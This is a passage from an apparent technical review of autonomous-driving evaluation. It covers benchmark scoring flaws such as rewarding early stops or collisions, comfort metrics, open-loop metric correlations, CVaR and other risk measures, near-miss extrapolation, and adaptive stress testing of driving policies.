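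Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own policy, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. When they programmed the car to stop permanently after 1.5 km, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, even though its average route completion fell from 69% to 11%. None of the good entries on the official leaderboard completed more than 18.1%. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them were stopping early, on purpose or in effect, though some may have got stuck.

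They proposed a normalised score, 100 · x · I, which always rises with distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this score for long routes and the official one for short routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of the leaderboard has since changed its penalty to favour finishing the route. This change removes the incentive to stop early, but it can't help a car that stops because the road is blocked and may leave that car worse off.

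### A corridor that closes

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested directly whether the driving score rewards pushing through a narrow gap. They parked two cars on opposite shoulders of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in 12 steps, from a free corridor of 3.64 metres to none. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and they set the narrowest acceptable corridor at 2.30 metres to allow for mirrors and a safety margin on each side. Eight of the widths were passable by this rule and four were blocked.

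Six learned policies and a rule-based expert, which reads positions directly from the simulator, drove each width three times. Each of the seven therefore had 12 runs in which the right action was to stop.

| Policy | Mean score, passable widths | Mean score, blocked widths | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Blocked runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
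| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and had the highest score on the blocked widths. The three drivers that stopped every time scored between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also made contact in every run, pushing one parked car as far as 55 metres, but it had the lowest score. The formula may explain this, since a completed route scores 60 with one vehicle collision and 36 with two. The driving score therefore doesn't always reward forcing a way through. But in one run with the corridor fully closed, BridgeDrive pushed past and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped under the same conditions and scored 39.1.

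Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with two curves for each policy, plotted against corridor width. The first shows commitment, the probability that the policy attempts the gap. The second shows competence, the probability that it gets through without contact. They note where each curve crosses one half and call the result a failure-boundary profile.

TFv6's commitment and competence curves cross one half at nearly the same width, 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it attempts roughly the gaps it can manage. It is cautious and refused 8 of its 24 passable runs. SimLingo attempts every gap, including the closed one, but gets through cleanly only from about 3.38 metres and keeps hitting things in narrower gaps. The two policies' scores on passable widths differ by 1.4 points.

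A second experiment showed the same weakness in the score. A vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres, enough for the car to pass. The rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, with an average score of 63.5. TF++ passed cleanly in 8 runs, refused to proceed in 25 and hit the machine in 3, with an average score of 50.8. The expert scored higher, though few people would call refusing a wide enough gap a worse mistake than hitting the machine every time.

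Bulat and colleagues also offer a summary number, decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ · (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not)

A policy that always stops gets a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that always goes gets at most 0.5. The reported scores are averages over the parked-car corridor and two experiments with left turns across oncoming traffic, in which the gaps between cars were sometimes too short to use. The expert scored 0.74, and TFv6 was the best learned policy at 0.60. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy, 0.26. On the turns, even the expert waited in only 13 of the 29 situations in which a car should have waited. TFv6 waited in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned policies in none.

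The labels behind these numbers depend partly on the researchers' choices. One of the four "blocked" widths, 2.07 metres, is wider than the car, and PlanT 2.0 drove through it without contact in all three of its runs. Bulat and colleagues excluded those runs from decision accuracy. For oncoming traffic, they counted a gap as usable if it was more than half a second longer than a car needs to cross. They also tried margins from zero to one second and relabelled the 2.07-metre width as passable. The expert and TFv6 stayed at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom, but the policies in between changed order.

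The scores are also noisy because CARLA does not reproduce a run exactly after a collision. Five repeats of the same run produced two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. With three runs per width, small differences between policies mean little, but the difference between 12 stops out of 12 and none is clear.

Decision accuracy counts each percentage point of clean passes as worth one percentage point of stops, which might be the wrong weighting when a person could be standing behind a blocked gap. In one experiment, researchers retrained a warehouse robot's navigation policy on demonstrations of driving through gaps. Afterwards it passed every passable gap cleanly, but it also drove at every blocked one. In a set of gaps that it had not trained on, it had stopped in all 15 blocked attempts before retraining and stopped in none afterwards. Its overall decision accuracy nevertheless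 rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

### Unfamiliar obstacles

These policies had at least seen parked cars in training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests what happens when the obstacle is new. It uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign.

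The success rates of seven learned policies fell by an average of 22.8% between the familiar and the altered routes, while their driving scores on the same drives fell by only 8.6%. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, and its driving score from 82.6 to 71.7. A car that hits an unfamiliar obstacle but finishes the route still gets 60 or 65 points out of 100, so much of the drop in success shows up as only a modest drop in driving score.

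Several of the failures suggest that the policies don't understand what a road is. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0 often failed to stop, although it receives the exact position of every object. In one such scene, TF++ detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed. When a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it, the four strongest policies went from near-perfect results to zero. PlanT 2.0 also went from a perfect result to zero at a construction site when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, apparently because it had learned to change lanes for cones.

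The policies did much better when they only had to slow down for something ahead. A combined measure of success rate and driving score fell by 7.2% in those situations, compared with 53.6% in those that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians at walking pace. The measure barely fell for a rule-based driver, but its developers had extended it to handle the new scenes, so this result shows only that the routes are drivable.

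Gerstenecker and colleagues deliberately chose strange scenes, and printed walls almost never appear on real roads, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The comparison between the two measures does carry over. Success rate, which gives no credit for a drive with a collision, reflected most of the change, while much of it did not show up in the driving score.

### Rewarding a car for standing still

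Benchmarks mismeasure comfort as well as safety. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight policies, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97.

The benchmark divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts a piece as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits. A stationary car meets every limit, so every second it waits counts as comfortable. The code also had errors that made moving cars' driving seem rougher than it was. It assumed ten measurements a second when there were twenty, which doubled the jerk, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too high. The two policies with the highest comfort scores,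 VAD and UniAD, stood still nearly half the time and had the lowest driving scores.

Correcting the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. Scoring each hundredth of the route, instead of each second, lowered it to 0.06. The original comfort score had also fallen as driving scores rose, which suggested that good driving had to be rough. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared policies at matched speeds using the corrected measure, they no longer found that trade-off, although eight policies are too few to rule out a weak one.

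They also entered a car that ignores its surroundings, driving at a constant 5 m/s and steering toward the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive it scored 48.57, while UniAD and VAD, two of the best-known policies in the field, scored 53.42 and 52.37. It completed two routes successfully, and the other two policies completed three each. Ten routes are too few to separate policies with scores this close, but a benchmark should separate a driving policy from a car that ignores the road. The penalty factors make the result less surprising, since a car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route scores 60.

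Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's default controller, which sometimes replaces a policy's steering with steering toward the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off, UniAD fell to 19.76 and completed no routes successfully, while VAD stayed at 52.49.

### Predicting the driving score from recordings

Running thousands of closed-loop drives takes time, so researchers would like to predict the outcome from an open-loop test. The oldest such measure is the distance between the planned path and the path a human took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this distance with driving scores for seven published policies and found no reliable relationship (a rank correlation of −0.36, which could easily be due to chance).

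A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, takes a policy's four-second plan and checks it against recorded traffic for collisions, leaving the road and other faults. It combines the results into the PDM Score:

PDM Score = no collision · stays on road · (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress)/12

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and Bench2Drive's driving score across eight policies with results on both benchmarks. Of this score's components, progress was the best predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, while the collision component had a correlation of only 0.45.

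All eight policies avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, so this measure varied too little to correlate strongly with the driving score. The driving score also gives a lot of credit for finishing a route, so a measure of progress should predict it well. These results therefore don't show that collisions matter less than progress.

SafeDrive had the best results of the eight policies on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it ranked third on the PDM Score and fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute the fifth place to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also say that the version of the benchmark that produced these eight scores reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score, so the low rank probably has another cause.

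When the PDM Score is averaged over many scenes, gains in progress can offset collisions. This is true even though an at-fault collision can reduce a scene's score to zero, which makes the metric look much stricter than the driving score. Raising progress by ten percentage points in every scene adds about 0.04 to the average, enough to offset a collision in roughly one scene in 22.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) got less encouraging results from a larger comparison, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, which tested 82 variants of one type of policy in CARLA. Two open-loop measures favoured by earlier research, which count only errors above a threshold, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The PDM Score also did worse than in earlier tests on nuPlan. The researchers' own measure gives more weight to errors made when the policy is uncertain. They detect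 uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its output changes. The measure's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, or 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty by comparing several separately trained networks.

A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation in driving scores. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the driving score, under which a car that hits another vehicle and finishes the route scores higher than one that stops for a blocked road 40% of the way along.

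## Measures of the worst outcomes

The mean return, the crash rate and measures of the worst few percent of drives give different weights to a rare crash among thousands of good drives, so they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. In the earlier example, a clean drive returns 95 for policy A and 96 for policy B, and a crash returns −100 for either. Policy A crashes once in a million drives and policy B once in a thousand.

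| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 95.0 | 95.8 | B |
| Failure probability | 0.0001% | 0.1% | A |
| 5% quantile | 95 | 96 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of drives (CVaR) | 95.0 | 92.1 | A |
| Worst of 500 drives, most likely result | 95 | 96 | B |
| Worst possible drive | −100 | −100 | tie |

A ranks first on failure probability because this measure doesn't include speed. Developers can also require the probability of a crash to stay below a set figure, which is called a chance constraint.

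The 5% quantile, or value at risk (VaR), is the return that a policy falls short of in 5% of its drives. Crashes rarer than that don't affect it. Even if B's crashes returned −1 billion, its 5% quantile would still be 96. B's 0.05% quantile, however, is −100.

The worst observed drive depends on how many drives are tested. Policy B has a 39% chance of crashing at least once in 500 drives and a 99% chance in 5,000, so it looks worse the more its developers test it. Optimising for the worst possible drive is no better. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) points out that a car that must never crash would stay in its garage.

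### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of drives. Among 1,000 typical drives by B, the worst 5% are one crash and 49 clean drives, so

5% CVaR of B = (−100 + 49 · 96)/50 = 92.1

A crashes so rarely that its 5% CVaR is still 95.0, which ranks it above B. But suppose engineers improve B until it crashes once in 10,000 drives. The worst 5% of those drives are one crash and 499 clean drives, which average 95.6. B now ranks above A again, although it still crashes a hundred times as often.

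The general rule follows from the same counting. If a policy crashes with probability p, and p is below α, then crashes make up a share p/α of the worst drives and clean drives make up the rest:

CVaR = clean return − (p/α) · (clean return − crash return)

When α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. A 5% CVaR therefore equals the mean with the loss from a crash multiplied by 20. For B, this is equivalent to changing the crash return from −100 to −3,824.

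| α | A | B, one crash in 1,000 | B, one crash in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 95.0 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| 5% | 95.0 | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| 1% | 95.0 | 76.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.1% | 94.8 | −100 | 76.4 |

The improved B scores lower than A only when α is below about 2%, whereas the original B does so at any α below about 20%. Once the crash rate p reaches α, the worst drives are all crashes, and more crashes don't lower the score. At α = 0.1%, a policy that crashed in half its drives would score −100, the same as B.

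A smaller α leaves fewer drives to estimate from. A test of 10,000 drives has only 100 in its worst 1%, and the improved B crashes once in such a test on average. It has a 37% chance of not crashing at all, in which case its CVaR is a perfect 96 at every α. One crash gives a 1% CVaR of 94.0, and two give 92.1. Dividing by α magnifies the effect of crashes and the random error in counting them by the same factor, so it takes about 170,000 drives for A's lead at the 1% level to reach twice its standard error.

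Real returns also vary for reasons other than crashes. Suppose that a tenth of all drives get stuck in traffic and return 40. The worst 5% of B's drives then include 49 traffic jams for every crash, and their average return is 37.2, compared with 40.0 for A. Preventing every crash would raise B's CVaR by 2.8 points, while avoiding the jams would raise it by about 55. A developer who wants to gauge danger may do better to apply CVaR to a separate measure of harm than to the whole return.

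### Coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone asked what properties any sensible measure of risk should have. They imagined an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover what each robot might cost, with all costs in money. The deposit is the robot's risk. Four of the properties they propose define what finance researchers call a coherent risk measure:

- Monotonicity: if one car costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
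- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two cars together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

Two more properties can be added to the four that define a coherent risk measure. First, if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. Second, the risk depends only on the probabilities of the costs, not on which events produce them. Any measure with all six properties is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α.

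The main argument for these properties is that measures without them lead to choices nobody would defend. One such measure, common in robotics, adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same conditions. The first controller is never worse, but its costs vary more, so it scores 3.75 against 3.44 for the second, and lower is better. Majumdar and Pavone also construct a case in which value at risk favors an option with a 20% chance of costing ten billion, because its cost at the chosen quantile is lower by 0.01.

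Value at risk is not subadditive, so a fleet's value at risk can exceed the sum of its cars' values. If each of two independent cars has a 4% chance of a crash costing 100, the 5% value at risk is zero for either car. Together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one crash, so the value at risk for the pair is 100. The 5% CVaR is 80 for each car and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for banks' market risk.

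The plain mean and the worst case also have all six properties. The axioms rule out some popular measures but give no reason to prefer CVaR to the mean.

CVaR can also give contradictory results when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a developer accepts a policy if its cost, averaged over the worst two-thirds of cases, is zero or less, with negative costs counting as gains. In light traffic the policy's cost is always 0. In heavy traffic it is 20, −20 or −20 with equal probability, so the worst two-thirds also average 0, and the policy is acceptable in both kinds of traffic. But if the developer doesn't know which kind is coming, and both are equally likely, the worst two-thirds are the 20 and three zeros, which average 5, so the policy is unacceptable. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, which removes the contradiction but gives a number that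 is harder to interpret.

### Is a correctly priced mean enough?

Expected-utility theory offers a simpler answer, which is to assign every outcome a number that reflects how good or bad it is and then maximise the average. On this view, B's score is flawed because the −100 does not reflect how bad that outcome is, so the −100 should be changed and the mean kept.

The argument for using mean harm is strong for a fleet, because mean harm per drive times the number of drives is the total harm the fleet does. Multiplying CVaR by the number of drives doesn't give that total. A regulator who moved from α = 5% to α = 1% would make each rare crash count five times as much without learning anything new about injuries.

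Majumdar and Pavone reply that adjusting a cost function until a robot behaves well easily turns into "cost function hacking", which can produce irrational behavior. The badly weighted rewards and benchmarks described earlier support them. But CVaR is calculated from the same weights, so a policy whose crashes are penalized too lightly can still pass, as the improved B does at 5%. Majumdar and Pavone also cite experiments in which people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, contrary to expected-utility theory. These experiments show how people choose, and a defender of the theory can answer that people choose badly.

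Unknown probabilities do matter for driving, because a simulator may produce dangerous situations less often than real roads do. CVaR gives some protection against this. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training with inaccurate simulators, explains that a policy's CVaR equals its mean return under the worst permitted shift in the probabilities. At α = 5%, the shift can make any kind of drive up to 20 times as common. Raising B's crash probability from 0.1% to 2% gives the same 92.1 as before. CVaR offers no protection against a situation that the simulator never produces, because its probability stays at zero after the shift.

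The expected-utility view seems right about the goal. But nobody knows how likely each outcome is, or how much weight to give it, well enough to trust one number, which is a good reason to report crash rates by severity next to the mean return.

### Training for the worst drives

Imitation can produce rare, severe failures even without a reward that weights outcomes badly. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared policies learned by imitation with the experts they copied on simulated robot control tasks such as walking. On most of the tasks, the imitators failed severely more often than the experts. Adding CVaR to the training objective reduced the problem.

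Three studies have applied CVaR to driving in some detail. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) trained a policy on left turns across traffic and on highway merges. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration, and the other drivers randomly yielded, ignored the car or sped up. A collision scored −50, an unfinished manoeuvre 0, and a finished one between 10 and 60 depending on speed. The policy received α as an input, so a user could choose its level of caution after training.

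Tang and colleagues then tested it in faster and denser traffic than it had trained on, with 100 drives per condition. On left turns it had no collisions at α = 0.3 or below and completed every turn. The merges went differently. In this table, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a standard method that maximises the mean return:

| Policy | Collisions in altered traffic | Completed merges |
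|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1.0 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1–5% | 95–99% |

The most cautious setting avoided collisions mainly by not merging, although it had completed every merge in familiar traffic. Tang and colleagues had first tried a collision penalty of −1,000, and those policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. CVaR works like a larger crash penalty, so the similar result is not surprising. The α = 1.0 policy is a poor stand-in for ordinary training because it should maximise the mean, but it collided in 15% of familiar left turns, while DDPG had no collisions.

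The method estimates CVaR by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, which fits rare crashes poorly. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as B's returns has a 5% CVaR of 83.0, while the true value is 92.1, and a 0.1% CVaR of 74.9, while the true value is −100. The paper's formula also subtracts 0.79 standard deviations at α = 0.02, where the exact formula for a normal distribution subtracts 2.42. If the code follows the paper, α is better understood as a setting that controls caution than as a true percentile.

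In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found a different problem, which they call blindness to success. Standard CVaR training runs a batch of drives and learns only from the worst fraction α. With their batches of 400 and an α of 1%, that leaves four drives. If a good strategy never appears among the worst drives, the policy can't learn it. In one of their maze tasks, the policy took the safe route in up to half of its attempts, but none of those attempts were in the worst 5%.

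Their method, CeSoR, starts with α at 1, so that the policy learns from every drive, and lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training. It also makes dangerous conditions more common in training and reweights the results to correct for this. They tested it in the Driving Game, in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, as closely as it can without colliding. The leader chooses an action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, or in about one drive in 25. The following car perceives the leader's actions 0.7 seconds late.

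In the worst 1% of drives, CeSoR's cost was 28% lower than the alternatives'. Its car kept more distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the policy trained on the mean still had. Standard CVaR training did worse than mean training even on CVaR. A policy's training objective is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in its worst drives, so developers have to measure that separately.

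In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used CVaR to reduce crashes during training. They trained several networks to predict the full range of returns from an action, without assuming that the returns follow a bell curve, and pooled the predictions. If one network predicts a rollover and the others don't, the mean barely changes but the CVaR falls sharply, so the car avoids actions whose results are uncertain. The car's speed limit rises as the predictions become more certain. They define α the opposite way, so α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of returns.

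In Stachowicz and Levine's simulation, the car rolled over 69 times while training on flat ground, compared with 287 times for a standard method, and its final speed was 6.8 m/s compared with 5.9. On bumpy ground, the totals were 100 and 363. Some of the reduction in rollovers came from gradually raising the speed limit, since without this the car rolled over 108 times on flat ground. They also trained a real car at one-tenth scale, which failed twice while the standard method's car failed four times, but these numbers are too small to mean much. All of these failures happened during training, so the counts don't give a crash rate for a finished policy. Stachowicz and Levine say their method doesn't provide the safety guarantee a full-sized car would need.

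### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied CVaR to larger driving models, but it rarely reports the tail itself. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, started from DrivoR, a camera-based policy that proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the best predicted score. They replaced that score with a prediction for each path under four possible futures, and ranked the paths by

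mean − 0.5 · (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 · standard deviation

with α at 20%. Apart from the last term, this is the average of the mean and the CVaR, so by the p/α rule a rare crash counts three times as much as in the mean. That is a mild correction, and four imagined futures can hardly represent a one-in-a-thousand event.

The average score on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark built from camera recordings of real streets, rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The extended PDM Score, which builds on the open-loop score described earlier, rose from 48.3 to 51.3. The risk-sensitive ranking accounted for only 0.7 of those points, and most of the improvement came from better predictions. Both results are averages, so they don't show whether the worst drives improved.

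In some tasks, a high average return doesn't conflict with avoiding the worst outcomes. In *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026), training with CVaR on a simulated highway gave both the highest return and a lower accident rate, which the paper attributes partly to return and safety being closely linked in that task. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses tasks designed so that the best action for the mean is not the best for CVaR, including a road network whose fast highways carry a small risk of an extreme penalty.

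CVaR can also reward doing nothing. In a maze from *Return Capping* (2025), a policy that never reaches its goal has a higher CVaR than one that takes a risky short cut, though a longer, safe route scores higher than both. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object to training with any single α, because the right amount of caution changes with the situation. They train a robot on many attitudes to risk and choose its actions to do well under the worst of them.

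### How hard the car hits

To include severity, a tester can give each crash a harm h and average over all n drives:

expected harm = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ)/n

where k is the number of crashes. The harm might be an estimated probability of serious injury, or something as crude as the square of the impact speed. Suppose one policy crashes at 2 m/s in one drive in 1,000, and another crashes at 10 m/s in one drive in 2,000. The policy with half as many crashes has 12.5 times as much expected harm by the squared-speed measure. The estimate is also noisier than a crash rate, because a few severe crashes can make up most of the total.

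*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* shows that a benchmark score that leaves out collision severity can hide large differences between policies. On HUGSIM's hardest tier, where other cars try to cause collisions, DrivoR scored 32.5 and a version trained by self-play scored 21.6. But over the whole benchmark, DrivoR's average speed in a collision was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play version, and a car has about seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. The researchers watched the drives and found that DrivoR tended to drive fast, which happened to carry it clear of the attacking cars, while the self-play version gave way to them and often got stuck.

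These speeds are averages over all drives that ended in a collision, with all tiers combined. They don't give the expected harm without the number of collisions, and a policy could lower its average by adding many low-speed collisions. But a higher score on the hardest tier is weak evidence of safer driving when the higher-scoring policy hits things at more than twice the speed. RiSE-Drive, which is built on DrivoR, raised the score on that tier to 39.2, but Zhao and colleagues don't report collision speeds.

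### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a tester can measure them in far fewer drives. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction:

TTC = gap / closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. A car following one metre behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it is in danger. TTC also doesn't measure how hard the driver would have to brake. At a TTC of 2 seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², while one closing at 30 m/s needs 7.5 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

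A score can include near-miss measures, as the PDM Score does with TTC. RiSE-Drive raised the TTC component from 88.0 to 91.3 on the harder stage of the extended test while making slightly less progress. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) penalises the CVaR of the car's shortfall from a safe distance. This penalty grows with the probability and size of a shortfall, so it can rise before a collision occurs.

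Extreme value theory goes further and estimates the crash rate from the near misses. It is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The tester picks a threshold u, say a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and takes the smallest TTC from each drive that falls below it. For a high enough bar, the amounts by which extreme values pass it follow nearly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, under fairly broad conditions. The tester fits that curve and extends it to a TTC of zero, which is a collision:

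crash probability ≈ s · (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here s is the share of drives with a near miss, σ measures how widely the near misses spread below the threshold, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes s · e^(−u/σ).

The answer is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 2% of drives have a near miss, u is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.25 seconds:

| ξ | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|
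| 0.1 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 477,000 |
| −0.2 | zero |

The standard error of ξ is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of near misses. A test of 5,000 drives would have about 100 near misses and a standard error of 0.1, so it could hardly distinguish the first three rows. If the true crash rate were one in 20,000 drives, the same test would have only a 22% chance of containing a crash. The near misses therefore add information, but not enough for a precise estimate.

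The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. That is plausible for a car that brakes a little late, but it fails for one that usually keeps a generous distance and occasionally doesn't detect a pedestrian, because its ordinary drives show no sign of the problem. Training a policy to keep its time to collision (TTC) above a threshold can also make the assumption false, by removing near misses but not the crashes that have other causes.

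Developers can check such an estimate in simulation. They fit the curve to near misses from a short test, then run the same policy until it has crashed often enough to measure the crash rate directly.

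## Finding the situations in which a policy fails

A good policy rarely crashes in situations drawn at random, so testers can save time by deliberately including hazards. They pick these hazards from recordings of real driving, write them by hand or use an algorithm to search for them. However, how often something happens in the test then no longer reflects how often it happens on the road.

### Picking rare situations from driving logs

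The simplest way to find hazardous situations is to look in recordings of real driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of 4,021 recordings from Waymo for policies that drive from camera images. Programs searched Waymo's logs using rules for categories such as construction zones, cyclists losing control, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Gemini, a multimodal language model, looked for rare objects. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%.

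In one batch of logs covering 6.39 million miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human review reduced that to about 2,000. The set's advertised frequency of "less than 0.03%" comes from this batch. It is the combined share of everything selected, so it doesn't give the frequency of any one situation. A flooded road is presumably much rarer than a car cutting in.

The test is open-loop, because realistic camera simulation would take too much computation. For each recording, human raters find the moment when the hazard becomes visible and choose three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A policy gets the score of the highest-rated path that its plan matches. At normal speeds, the plan matches a path at the three-second mark if it is within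 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. The score falls quickly outside those limits, but never below 4.

Under these rules, a policy that produced disastrous plans instead of perfect ones in 1% of the recordings would lower its average score by at most 0.06 points. The six competition entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99.

Even a stricter score would not give a crash rate. If a test set contains equal numbers of busy intersections and animals on the road, a policy that fails only in a tenth of the intersections gets the same average as one that fails only in a tenth of the animal encounters. But if busy intersections are 100 times as common in real driving, the first policy will fail 100 times as often. To calculate a crash rate, a tester needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs in real driving, and also the policy's failure rate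 in the 99.97% of driving that the selection left out.

Another way to select recordings is to find those in which the policy fails. In *World Engine* (2026), a lightweight simulator runs the policy's planned path against each recording and flags those in which the car hits something or leaves the road. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody wrote a rule for, but only in kinds of situation that the fleet has already recorded. A set built from one policy's failures is also harder for that policy than for others, so a different policy may score better on it without being safer.

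### Writing scenarios by hand

Engineers can also script a hazard. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) based their scenarios on NHTSA's database of situations that often lead to crashes, including blind left turns, highway merges and pedestrians in crosswalks. A parameter sweep runs one scenario many times with different parameter values, as Bulat and colleagues did with their 12 corridor widths. The results are easy to interpret because they show the values at which the policy starts to fail.

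Sweeps only work for a handful of parameters. Trying ten values each for the speeds of two cars, the gap between them and the moment of a lane change takes 10,000 runs. With eight parameters it takes 100 million. Varying four numbers at each of 24 time steps gives 96 parameters and 10⁹⁶ combinations. Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill raise this problem in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024) and warn that a fixed list of scenarios can bias development towards that list.

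### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) replaces the sweep with an adversary, a second policy that learns to make the tested one fail. It came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using it on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where it turned up several categories of near mid-air collision. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph:

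1. The tester defines a failure, here a collision, and a probability model for the disturbances. In this model the pedestrian keeps a steady course on average and the sensors have no error on average. Larger deviations are less likely.
2. At each time step, the adversary chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
3. The simulator applies these choices and the car reacts. The adversary receives a penalty that grows with how unlikely its choices were.
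4. If the car hits the pedestrian, the run ends with no further penalty. If time runs out first, the adversary loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adversary, and the process repeats.

The penalties add up to something meaningful. If the disturbances a₁ to a_T are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

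log p(a₁, …, a_T) = log p(a₁) + … + log p(a_T)

If an adversary is penalized by −log p(a) at each step, and heavily penalized for not causing a crash, its best strategy is to find the most likely sequence of actions that ends in one. Koren and colleagues replaced the exact logarithm with a related measure of distance from the expected disturbance. The penalty per metre helps early on, before the adversary has caused any crashes to learn from.

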